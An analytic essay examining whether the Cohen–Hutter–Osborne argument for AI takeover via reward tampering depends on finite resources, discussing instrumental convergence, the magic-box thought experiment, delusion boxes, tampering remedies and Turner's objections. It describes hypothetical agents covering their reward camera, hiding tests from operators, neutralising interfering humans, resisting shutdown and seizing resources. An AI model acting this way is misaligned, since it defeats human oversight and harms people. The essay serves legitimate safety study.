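# Resource competition and power-seeking in reward-maximising AI agents: does the argument depend on finite resources?

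## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a method in artificial intelligence in which a program receives a number, called a reward, and learns how to make that number large over time. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat people at chess and Go. Some researchers argue that a far more capable program of this kind would threaten human survival. They think it would take control of how its reward is delivered, then use every available resource to keep that control, leaving people without the energy they need to grow food. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) derived this conclusion from six assumptions about the program and its surroundings.

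Michael Cohen, the paper's first author and a researcher at Oxford, tied the conclusion to scarcity in an interview that year with Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site. He said he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen" if resources were infinite, but that with finite resources "there's unavoidable competition for these resources". The remark reached a wide readership through pages that relayed the interview, such as Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* and Futurism's *We're Doomed*. The Slashdot headline, which was Motherboard's own, needs a correction. Marcus Hutter, the second author, held a post at DeepMind, but the company said in a statement reported in Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* that it was not involved and that Hutter had contributed as a university professor.

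Cohen's contrast suggests that the danger comes partly from the kind of agent and partly from the limits of the world it acts in. Separating these two sources requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and economics.

### The terms

A household robot that tidies a kitchen can illustrate the terms. Each evening the owner inspects the room and types a score between 0 and 1 on a screen, which the robot reads through its camera. The robot is an **agent**, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Washing a pan is an **action**. The robot's **policy** is the rule that picks its next action based on everything it has observed so far, such as "wash the pans first if the sink is full". The score is its **reward**.

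At first the robot doesn't know which actions raise the score, so it has to learn this from experience. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to one patient after another to cure the most people. In Thompson's example, the action is choosing a treatment and the reward is a cured patient.

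A **reward-maximising agent** chooses its actions because it expects them to bring the most reward. A robot trained with reward need not be such an agent. In this kind of training, engineers adjust a system so that behaviour that earned high reward becomes more frequent. The result might be a robot that washes pans out of habit, without estimating future reward. The argument is about reward-maximising agents, and whether training produces them is a separate question.

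"The most reward" needs a definition too, since a good score tonight may cost a bad one tomorrow. The usual definition is a discounted sum. If r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's and so on, the agent tries to make

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

as large as it can. The **discount factor** γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a score thirty evenings away counts for about 4 per cent of the same score tonight; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 74 per cent. A perfect score every evening for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The total is finite even though the evenings never end, and an agent with γ close to 1 has far more at stake in the distant future.

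The robot cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so it compares actions by their **expected value**, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that washing the pans by hand reliably earns a reward of 0.7, while the old dishwasher earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise floods the floor and earns 0. The expected values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the robot washes by hand. If a spare part would raise the dishwasher's chance of success to 0.9, using the machine with the part would have the higher expected value, and the robot has a reason to get the part or the money to buy it. Getting the money is then an **instrumental goal**, something the agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. This goal follows from the expected values, without anyone having programmed the robot to seek money.

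Money is also a **resource**, meaning anything that lets an agent who has it do more. Other resources include energy, matter and computing capacity. A **rival resource** becomes unavailable to everyone else when one party uses it. If the house runs on a battery, the charge the robot uses cannot also heat the oven. A recipe is not rival, because the owner still has it after the robot copies it. Rivalry is different from scarcity. If a house had an endless supply of electricity but only one socket, the robot and the owner could still compete over the socket.

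**Power** is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A robot with a full battery, the house keys and the owner's bank card has more power than a robot with none of these, regardless of what either robot does. Resources are one source of power, and influence over people or permission to act can be others.

### Where the claim about resources comes from

The idea that an AI system would gather resources whatever its goal predates Cohen's paper by more than a decade. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. They include the tendencies of a system to acquire resources, protect itself, improve itself and preserve its own goals.

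Omohundro's reasoning starts from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average number. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave an example of an agent that falls short of this standard. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off in their own judgement, and others can exploit the flaw for money. He expected a system able to inspect and rewrite itself to remove such flaws and so come close to maximising expected utility. His claim about resources is that, for almost all goals, an agent can do better with more space, time, free energy and matter, and that a goal that makes no mention of other people gives it no reason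 to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot built only to play chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if more resources help the robot to play better chess, it should try to get them. In his longer treatment, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing capacity to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Acquiring resources early lets it use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to take resources that others already hold. He also noted a benign side, since the same pressure favours new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

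In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the idea more cautiously and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they care about, not because they have a drive to file.

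Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no social rivals would not necessarily stop at a modest level of resources, such as the computers needed to run its own mind. He was answering the objection that much human accumulation is about status, mates and influence, which such an agent might have no reason to seek. First, with mature technology an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster and longer computation, backup systems and perimeter defences, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, the agent would only need to build and launch a single self-reproducing space probe to gain, in time, the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each extra unit of resources added very little.

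Bostrom applied the second reason even to an agent that cared only about what happened in one small volume of space. Such an agent would still have grounds to harvest the cosmos around it, to calculate better uses for that volume and to build stronger defences for it. An agent with the final goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, provided that acquiring them didn't sacrifice anything that mattered to it. Discounting the future would not stop this either, because it shrinks distant losses by the same factor as distant gains. A probe worth launching today would not stop being worth launching merely because the launch was a hundred million years away.

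Bostrom allowed that an agent may not benefit from acquiring more resources if expanding would use up too many of them, or if it lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful. The same may be true if it has rivals of similar strength, for instance if it starts late and finds the accessible resources already taken. He wrote that such strategic considerations are poorly understood and could qualify his examples in important ways. His strongest statements are about what he calls a singleton, an agent that faces no serious opposition.

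### The argument in six steps

Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker have goals about the world outside them. Cohen and his co-authors applied the claim about resources to an agent whose goal is its own reward. Their argument has six steps.

1. **The agent maximises reward.** It follows whichever policy has the highest expected discounted sum. The household robot cleans because cleaning has brought good scores, and it would give up cleaning for any policy that promised more.

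2. **Control of the reward signal becomes valuable to the agent.** The robot's camera can see a 1 because the kitchen is clean and the owner is pleased, or because the robot has stuck a piece of paper with a 1 on it over the screen. Cohen and Hutter use almost the same case in The Conversation: a magic box displays how good the world is as a number, and a camera shows that number to the agent. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try covering the box, find that its reward followed the camera, and from then on work to maximise what the camera sees.

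3. **More resources always make that control safer or longer-lasting.** Asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering people could all damage the camera, and Cohen and Hutter hold that more energy can always reduce the risk further. In the kitchen, the robot might begin with a lock on the door and go on to a spare camera, a backup battery and a guard. Alexander Turner described the same pattern in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with a theorem-proving program that turns the Earth into computers because each addition makes it slightly more likely to settle its conjecture.

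4. **Those resources are finite and rival.** There is only so much usable energy within reach, and what the agent spends on a fortress for its camera nobody can spend on a farm. Cohen's "short version", which he posted on Twitter and IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* reproduced, joins this step to the one before it: energy can always raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever, "but we need some energy to grow food".

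5. **The agent would win a contest for them.** Cohen told Motherboard that people who compete with something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn" should not expect to win. In their article he and Hutter present this openly as an assumption, in two parts: that an agent could gain so much power at all, and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition.

6. **Humans lose what they live on.** The owner of the house finds the battery empty and the oven cold. On the scale of the planet, the agent's use of energy leaves none for agriculture. Nothing in this step requires the agent to be hostile. The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence makes the point in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* with a chess program, which can crush an opponent without any feeling of rivalry.

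The first three steps are about the agent. They concern what it maximises, what it learns about the source of its reward, and whether more resources ever stop being useful to it. The fourth step is about the world, since the amount of energy within reach and the possibility of sharing it do not depend on anyone's goals. The fifth step, the contest, involves both, because its outcome depends on how the agent's abilities compare with those of the people and institutions that oppose it, and on what each side has at the start. The last step is about the world, specifically what human bodies need and whether they could get it from somewhere else.

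Cohen's remark about infinite resources changes the fourth step but not the description of the agent. A robot in a house with unlimited electricity would have the same reason to protect its camera and the same use for more locks and guards, but it would no longer have to take the owner's share of the electricity to get them. The word "always" in the third step matters just as much. If another lock eventually added nothing, the robot could stop there and leave the rest of the battery to the owner, however small the battery was.

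## Why would a reward-maximising agent want to control its own reward?

An agent that maximises reward has to work out what its reward depends on, because nobody can give it a complete description of the world. Cohen and colleagues describe the difficulty as distinguishing a message from what it refers to. Designers send a large reward to signal that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent must work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has a reason to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

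Cohen went through the assumptions behind this argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first four imply that the agent would test where its reward comes from and then try to control the source. The other two concern its ability to take over the world.

### The magic box and the camera

In the magic-box example, the box displays a number from 0 to 1 that shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A program reads the digits in the camera's image and passes the result to the agent as its reward. Cohen stipulates that the box is always right, which rules out the problem of people rewarding the wrong thing, as when a program playing a boat-racing game collects bonus items instead of finishing the race. If the argument works even for a perfect box, choosing the reward more carefully would not remove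 the agent's incentive to control it.

The interviewers asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that a learning algorithm selects actions using past actions and observations, and that he had seen no convincing proposal for where such an instruction would enter the calculation, though he did not claim that the task is impossible. Language models follow written instructions today, but they learned to do so from examples and ratings, which also reach them through a physical channel.

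After some time, two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. Under the **distal model**, reward equals the number on the box. Under the **proximal model**, reward equals the number the camera records. Cohen took the terms from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content. "Proximal" here means closer to the agent's computation. There are other proximal models, such as one in which reward equals the number that the digit-reading program sends along a wire. All these models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

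### The four assumptions

Cohen first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a human does. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, each fifty times. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to guess what earns points and test those guesses, then spend the remaining rounds on whatever worked. Experience with earlier games helps it guess, for example, that a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but some games will still surprise it. Cohen thinks that many difficult and valuable jobs are more like this series of games than like a single fixed game.

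The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes judging when information is worth the effort of getting it. Cohen cautioned that this assumption need not hold, because he has designed an agent that violates it. He claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce agents that meet this assumption unless someone made a special effort to prevent it.

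The third assumption concerns the agent's **prior**, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Cohen assumes that the prior does not overwhelmingly favour the distal model. He thinks a chess program would fail this condition. Its reward could come from winning at chess, or from a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and registers a win. The second hypothesis is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it, and the agent could hardly test it using only chess moves. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and wiring can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

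The designers might try to train the agent out of the proximal model by covering the camera themselves a few times during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen answers that a slightly amended proximal model would still fit the training data, one in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Repeating such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated, relative to the distal one, that the agent would ignore it, but Cohen regards this as an open research question.

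Finally, Cohen assumes that the agent can experiment without losing much. He considers this very likely, since a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find a way to do so. Putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera would be enough.

### What the agent learns from the paper

In an example with invented numbers, the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the distal model and 0.1 to the proximal model. After a thousand ordinary rewards, these probabilities are unchanged because both models predicted every reward equally well.

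The agent now writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. To allow for a faulty reading, suppose that each model gives its own prediction a 99 per cent chance and the other number a 1 per cent chance. The agent receives a 1. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the proximal model is

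(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

A second test with the same result and independent errors raises the probability of the proximal model above 0.999. Five such tests would outweigh even a prior of a billion to one against that model. A strong prior therefore preserves the agent's belief in the distal model only if it keeps the agent from running the tests.

Whether it runs them depends on the value of the information. Let p be the probability of the proximal model, g the extra reward per step that the agent would gain by controlling the camera if that model is true, and c the reward it gives up to make the test. If one test takes one step and settles the matter, it is worth making when

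p × g × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = p × g × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, so g = 0.4. Suppose also that it earns nothing during the test, so c = 0.6.

| Prior for the proximal model | Discount factor γ | Expected gain | Cost | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.6 | No |
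| One in a billion | 0.99 | 0.00000004 | 0.6 | No |

With a prior of 0.1, the agent runs the test only if γ is above about 0.94. In Cohen's own example, which combines both obstacles, an agent that thinks one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards should not run the test. He drew the same conclusion about short-sighted agents in general. An experiment uses up a larger share of the time they care about, so the assumption that experimenting sacrifices little fails.

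The reward lost by using the paper may be the smallest part of what the agent risks. The operators might see the paper and switch the agent off for good, which would lose it all its future reward. In the first row of the table, the test would be a bad bet if the chance of this were above roughly 5 per cent. The agent also gains only if it can keep control of the camera after learning that control increases its reward. An agent that could neither hide its test nor defend the camera afterwards might do better to carry on working, whatever it suspected about its reward.

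One of the interviewers objected that an agent this capable could simply rewrite its own code. Cohen answered that rewriting the code would not raise the number the camera records, so an agent that had settled on the camera hypothesis would have no reason to do it. An agent that believed its reward was the value in a certain memory cell could set that cell to the maximum, but it would still need to stop people from resetting the cell or shutting down the computer.

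An agent convinced of the distal model would try to make the world better, if the box is right. Cohen allowed that it might still seek power to make sure everything went well. Controlling the reward signal is therefore only one possible motive for seeking power.

### The delusion box

A decade before Cohen's paper, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can alter their own inputs. They started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying the limits of what real agents might do. They then placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends the box a short program that changes the observation before the agent receives it.

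If reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to deliver a 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculated how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it will do so. Call this probability P, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

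P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 71 per cent for r̄ = 0.6 and about 91 per cent for r̄ = 0.9, so an agent that does better by honest work must be more confident. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach the required confidence. Cohen's assumptions about hypotheses and about experiments that sacrifice little reward give a reason why an agent would explore that much.

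Other objectives also fail in this setting. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations would also use the box, and so would an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both would stop seeing the real world, because they would have to replace their real observations with convenient ones. The reward-maximising agent needs to replace only its reward, so it can still observe the world. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it can learn little from observations it has written itself.

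Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only program that could replace the agent was a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. An intact reward agent can set the box to deliver a reward of 1, so it gets full reward exactly as long as its code survives. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They argued this only for the special case of an agent that already knows its environment, but expected learning agents to approach the same behaviour.

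### Designs that remove the incentive

Designers can avoid some of these incentives by changing what the agent optimises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to tamper with reward. An agent may change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it may change the information that program receives. The delusion box and the covered camera are examples of the second.

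Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through the parts of the world they affect, to the agent's reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Influencing something, such as the reward function, can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to a reward. A chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. So they claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

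In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent that plays optimally sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

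One remedy is to make the agent judge its future by the reward function it has now. A future change to the function then has no direct value to the agent. If the agent takes into account that a changed function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which is the goal-preserving behaviour that Omohundro predicted. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it accepts the user's correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

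Another design treats the user's feedback as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent never observes directly. When the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. This comes close to building in the distal model, but the designers must specify how feedback relates to the user's real wishes, because the agent cannot learn that relation from data without observing the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may want more information than people would like to give, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

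In a third design, the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. All these guarantees depend on conditions that may fail in practice. For example, the reward function must be private, because an agent might otherwise change it to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a suitable combination of designs can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes. Cohen's conclusion therefore applies to agents that maximise the reward they actually receive.

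### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alexander Turner denies that training would normally produce such an agent. His objection became known in 2022 as the claim that reward is not the optimization target, and the host of Hear This Idea put it to Cohen in that form. Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

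Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover that the button controls its training. If its goal by then is tidiness, it can foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to care about the button instead, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

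He also points to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people do not organise their lives around that aim. So the fact that training selects for reward does not, in general, imply that the trained agent wants reward.

Cohen replied with his example of a series of video games. An agent that meets a new game must learn during play what counts as success, and it can do so only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen doesn't think it matters whether anyone calls that observation "reward". A chatbot might treat its user saying "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success. The score and the user's praise both have to reach the agent physically, so the agent can interfere with them. If someone says that a chess program just wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that it is convinced reward comes from winning,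 and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. He thinks his wording makes clear how strong a built-in bias the program needs to stay convinced.

Cohen added that a system could hardly become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. For example, an agent that always found its prize at the right-hand edge of the screen might wrongly learn to go right instead of seeking the prize. Cohen expects a capable agent to test both goals when the prize moves, and thinks that agents that cannot do so will be less capable as a result.

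He answered that evolution is a slow optimiser, shaped only by lives that people have actually led. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted human motives to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate imagined cases like this and correct the agent before it met real ones.

The games show that an agent with changing tasks must treat some observations as evidence about what to do, but not that it would come to value the evidence more than the thing the evidence is about. The agent that holds paper in front of its camera learns that the paper raises the number it receives as well as a better world would. This gives it a reason to use the paper only if it already wants the number. An agent that wants a better world learns from the same experiment that paper can fool its camera, which is a reason to keep the view clear.

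Cohen could respond that training would push the agent towards pursuing the reward number, since the number determines what gets reinforced whenever it doesn't match the state of the world it is meant to measure. That is a good reply if the agent tampers with its reward, or imagines doing so, while training continues. If the number and the world always match during training, the rewards alone don't favour either one as the agent's goal, and the outcome depends on which goal the system learns more easily. Cohen has not shown that the system would more easily learn to pursue the number.

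Turner's case is also incomplete. His account of which computations get reinforced is plausible but unproven, and evolution shows that selection for something can fail to make it a goal, but not how often. Cohen's series of games is a wide mix of tasks, and Turner conceded in his original argument that such a mix might reinforce thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common.

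### More recent contributions

Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that an agent will pursue reward directly, although he still predicts that standard training will not produce this spontaneously. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, a follow-up on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, he grants that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. But he maintains that prominent thinkers were mistaken in 2022 when they seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers by definition. He also distinguishes an agent that finds an unintended way to pass a task, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its code, from one that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

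A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that the two categories are as distinct as Turner suggests. Another commenter replied by proposing to draw the causal chain that leads to reward, then ask where on it the agent intervenes or where its plans are aimed. This brings the dispute back to Cohen's terms, since the box, the camera and the wire are points on such a chain. It also allows for intermediate cases, such as an agent that aims at the output of a test program but not at the signal that follows.

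The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends before deployment, which then only act on what they have learned, from agents that keep learning from feedback while they act, as people do. Cohen's reply to Turner fits the continual learners best, because a reward signal still reaches them and can still correct their idea of the goal. It also covers an agent with fixed training that works out each new task from scores or users' comments, provided that those observations are what it ultimately pursues.

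Some formal work avoids the dispute by assuming that the agent optimises reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer has a true reward function over outcomes that is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises an approximation, such as one inferred from people's choices between pairs of alternatives. The risk in this model comes from the gap between the two functions. Cohen's magic box has no such gap as long as nobody covers the camera, so a better approximation would help the designer in the 2026 model but would not help with Cohen's problem. Neither model explains how training would give an agent its assumed goal.

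## Why would an agent already getting full reward keep acquiring resources?

Suppose the household robot has taped a 1 in front of its camera and now receives the highest possible reward every evening. One might expect it to stop there. Manipulating a reward signal directly like this is usually called *wireheading*, and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's 2014 account of how AI could go badly wrong, lists it among the possible failures.

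But a reward of 1 tonight doesn't guarantee a reward of 1 tomorrow. The agent's expected total reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ) only if nothing can ever interrupt the rewards. As long as there is some chance that the camera will break or the owner will pull off the paper, the agent can still raise its expected total.

### The security margin

If an agent could cut its chance of losing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so. The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that an agent could settle for less than taking over the world. It might seal off its surroundings, show itself pieces of paper and keep people from interfering. Cohen answered, "But what if a comet comes?" One interviewer said the agent would have to weigh this danger against the resources a defence would take. Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that spending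 energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this sense into an agent.

In this calculation, energy use matters only if it affects the reward. If the agent diverts a power station from a city to a comet defence, the blackout doesn't by itself lower the sum. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use, but the penalty would reach the agent through the same channel as the rest of the reward, and an agent that controlled the channel could remove it.

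In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter concluded that people would have to compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". This conclusion depends on their claim that more energy can always make the reward safer, which is not one of Cohen's six assumptions. An agent of this kind prefers a safer reward by definition, but whether more energy can always make the reward safer is an engineering question.

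Threats to the reward also differ in urgency. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) treats people as the intelligent threats to such an agent, and describes an agent that neutralises them and secures maximal reward from then on. The robot's owner could notice the piece of paper this week, while a dangerous comet might not arrive for thousands of years. Most of the early gain in security would therefore come from stopping human interference, and later gains from guarding against increasingly rare accidents.

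### How much is extra security worth?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive is. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it controls the signal. At each step there is a chance h that it loses control for good, after which it receives nothing. The reward t steps from now is discounted by γᵗ, and the agent still has control by then with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Its expected total is therefore

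V = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

V rises whenever h falls, so as long as h is above zero the agent gains something from reducing it further.

The agent may have to take a risk to get the resources for better protection. Suppose the attempt fails with probability q. If it fails, the agent loses all its future reward, and if it succeeds, the agent's expected total future reward immediately rises from V to V′. The attempt is worth making if (1 − q)V′ is greater than V, or equivalently if q is below 1 − V/V′.

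| Discount factor γ | Chance of loss per step | V before | V after | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ cut to 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 | 909,000 | 45% |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ cut to 10⁻⁸ | 909,000 | 990,000 | 8% |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ cut to 10⁻⁹ | 990,000 | 999,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 10⁻⁶ cut to 10⁻⁷ | 99.9901 | 99.9990 | 0.009% |

Suppose each step lasts a day and an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of losing control each day, so it can expect to lose control in roughly 2,700 years. An agent with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ looks ahead about that far, and would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent of losing everything to cut the daily risk by nine tenths. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks ahead about three months. It is very unlikely to lose control in that time, so it should refuse any attempt to cut the daily risk if the chance of losing everything is above about one in 11,000.

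Heavier discounting makes the attempt less attractive, because the agent takes the risk at the start and the extra reward arrives over the following years. Bostrom's point that discounting shrinks distant losses as much as distant gains therefore doesn't apply here. Even the patient agent gains less from each further tenfold cut.

Cohen's figures give a much weaker incentive than the first row of the table, because they describe the chance of losing full reward at any time in a million years, rather than at each step. Even if a loss meant no reward for the whole period, the improvement would add less than one part in a million to the expected total. The agent should then accept at most about a nine-in-ten-million risk of losing everything, and building a defence against comets could easily be riskier than that.

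Cohen conceded something similar on Hear This Idea when explaining why an agent would not take its own computer apart. He said that once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, with perhaps a one-in-ten-billion doubt left, doing things that nobody has done before becomes less of a good idea. The same caution would apply to converting a continent's farmland into a fortress, since that is also unprecedented.

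A tiny gain can still be reason enough for an agent to act if the risk is even smaller. An agent that faces armies needs a strong reason to attack them, but one that has already defeated all opposition could perhaps take over one more field for solar panels at almost no risk to itself. It would give no weight to the people who ate from that field, so an improvement of one part in a billion might be enough for it to take the field.

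### Making the reward last longer

The agent could also want more resources without facing any threat. Its computer and camera need energy to run. If it has a fixed stock of energy and uses the same amount at every step, doubling the stock doubles the number of steps for which it can collect reward. If the agent doesn't discount the future, its total reward also doubles, even though the reward at each step is capped at 1.

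With discounting, a stock that lasts N steps gives a total reward of (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which levels off as N grows. For γ = 0.99, the total is about 63 for a stock that lasts 100 steps and about 87 for one that lasts 200. At 1,000 steps it is above 99.99, and no stock can bring it above 100. So duration, like security, gives a short-sighted agent only a weak reason to keep acquiring resources once it has a moderate supply.

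When the stock of energy is fixed, using energy for one purpose also leaves the agent less for others. Suppose the robot's battery can run it for 1,000 evenings, and a guard for the camera would use as much charge as the robot itself. With the guard, the battery lasts only 500 evenings. If the robot doesn't discount future reward and the chance of losing the camera is 1 in 10,000 per evening, it can expect a total reward of about 952 without the guard. A perfect guard would reduce this to 500, so the robot should do without one. If the chance of losing the camera is 1 in 100 per evening, the robot can expect only about 100 without the guard, compared with 500 with it, so it should use the guard.

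Spending more energy on protection is therefore sometimes a mistake even by the agent's own standard. This doesn't help the owner much, because the robot would save the charge for its own later evenings instead of leaving it for the oven. In both cases the robot would do better with a second battery.

The duration argument is weaker if the agent runs on a steady flow of energy, such as sunlight, and needs only a small part of it. More stored fuel would then be useful only during interruptions or after the source ran out. How much stored fuel the agent wants depends on how much energy its equipment uses and how far ahead it plans.

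### Does more equipment always mean less risk?

Spare cameras illustrate the case for Cohen and Hutter's premise. Suppose each camera independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the robot loses its reward only if all of them fail. Two cameras bring the risk down to 1 in 100, and three to 1 in 1,000. The risk never reaches zero, so another camera always helps.

Real backups often share weaknesses. If all the cameras contain the same faulty chip, one event could disable them together, and adding more cameras of the same kind wouldn't reduce that part of the risk. New equipment can also introduce dangers of its own. Suppose each camera adds a chance of 1 in 100,000 of starting a fire that destroys the whole arrangement. The risk with n cameras is then about

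0.1ⁿ + 0.00001 × n.

Five cameras bring this down to about 6.0 in 100,000, and a sixth raises it to about 6.1 in 100,000. The robot should stop at five even if cameras are free.

Cohen and Hutter could answer that the robot has uses for its energy besides adding cameras, such as making better chips, moving the existing cameras further apart or running calculations to look for faults it has missed. It could also save the energy for a danger it hasn't thought of. This makes it plausible that an agent is nearly always at least as safe with more energy as with less, provided it can store the surplus safely.

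Still, extra energy can leave an agent no worse off without making it safer, and in that case the agent has no security reason to take it. Getting the energy also carries risks, because someone has to build the panels and transmission lines, and that work could go wrong or draw attention. Cohen and Hutter support their "always" with examples of things that could damage the camera, but they don't show that some use of energy would reduce the total risk at every level, after allowing for the dangers of getting and using it.

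### Could the agent take the resources?

An incentive to take the world's energy endangers people only if the agent can act on it. Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions concern this ability. He defended them in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone.

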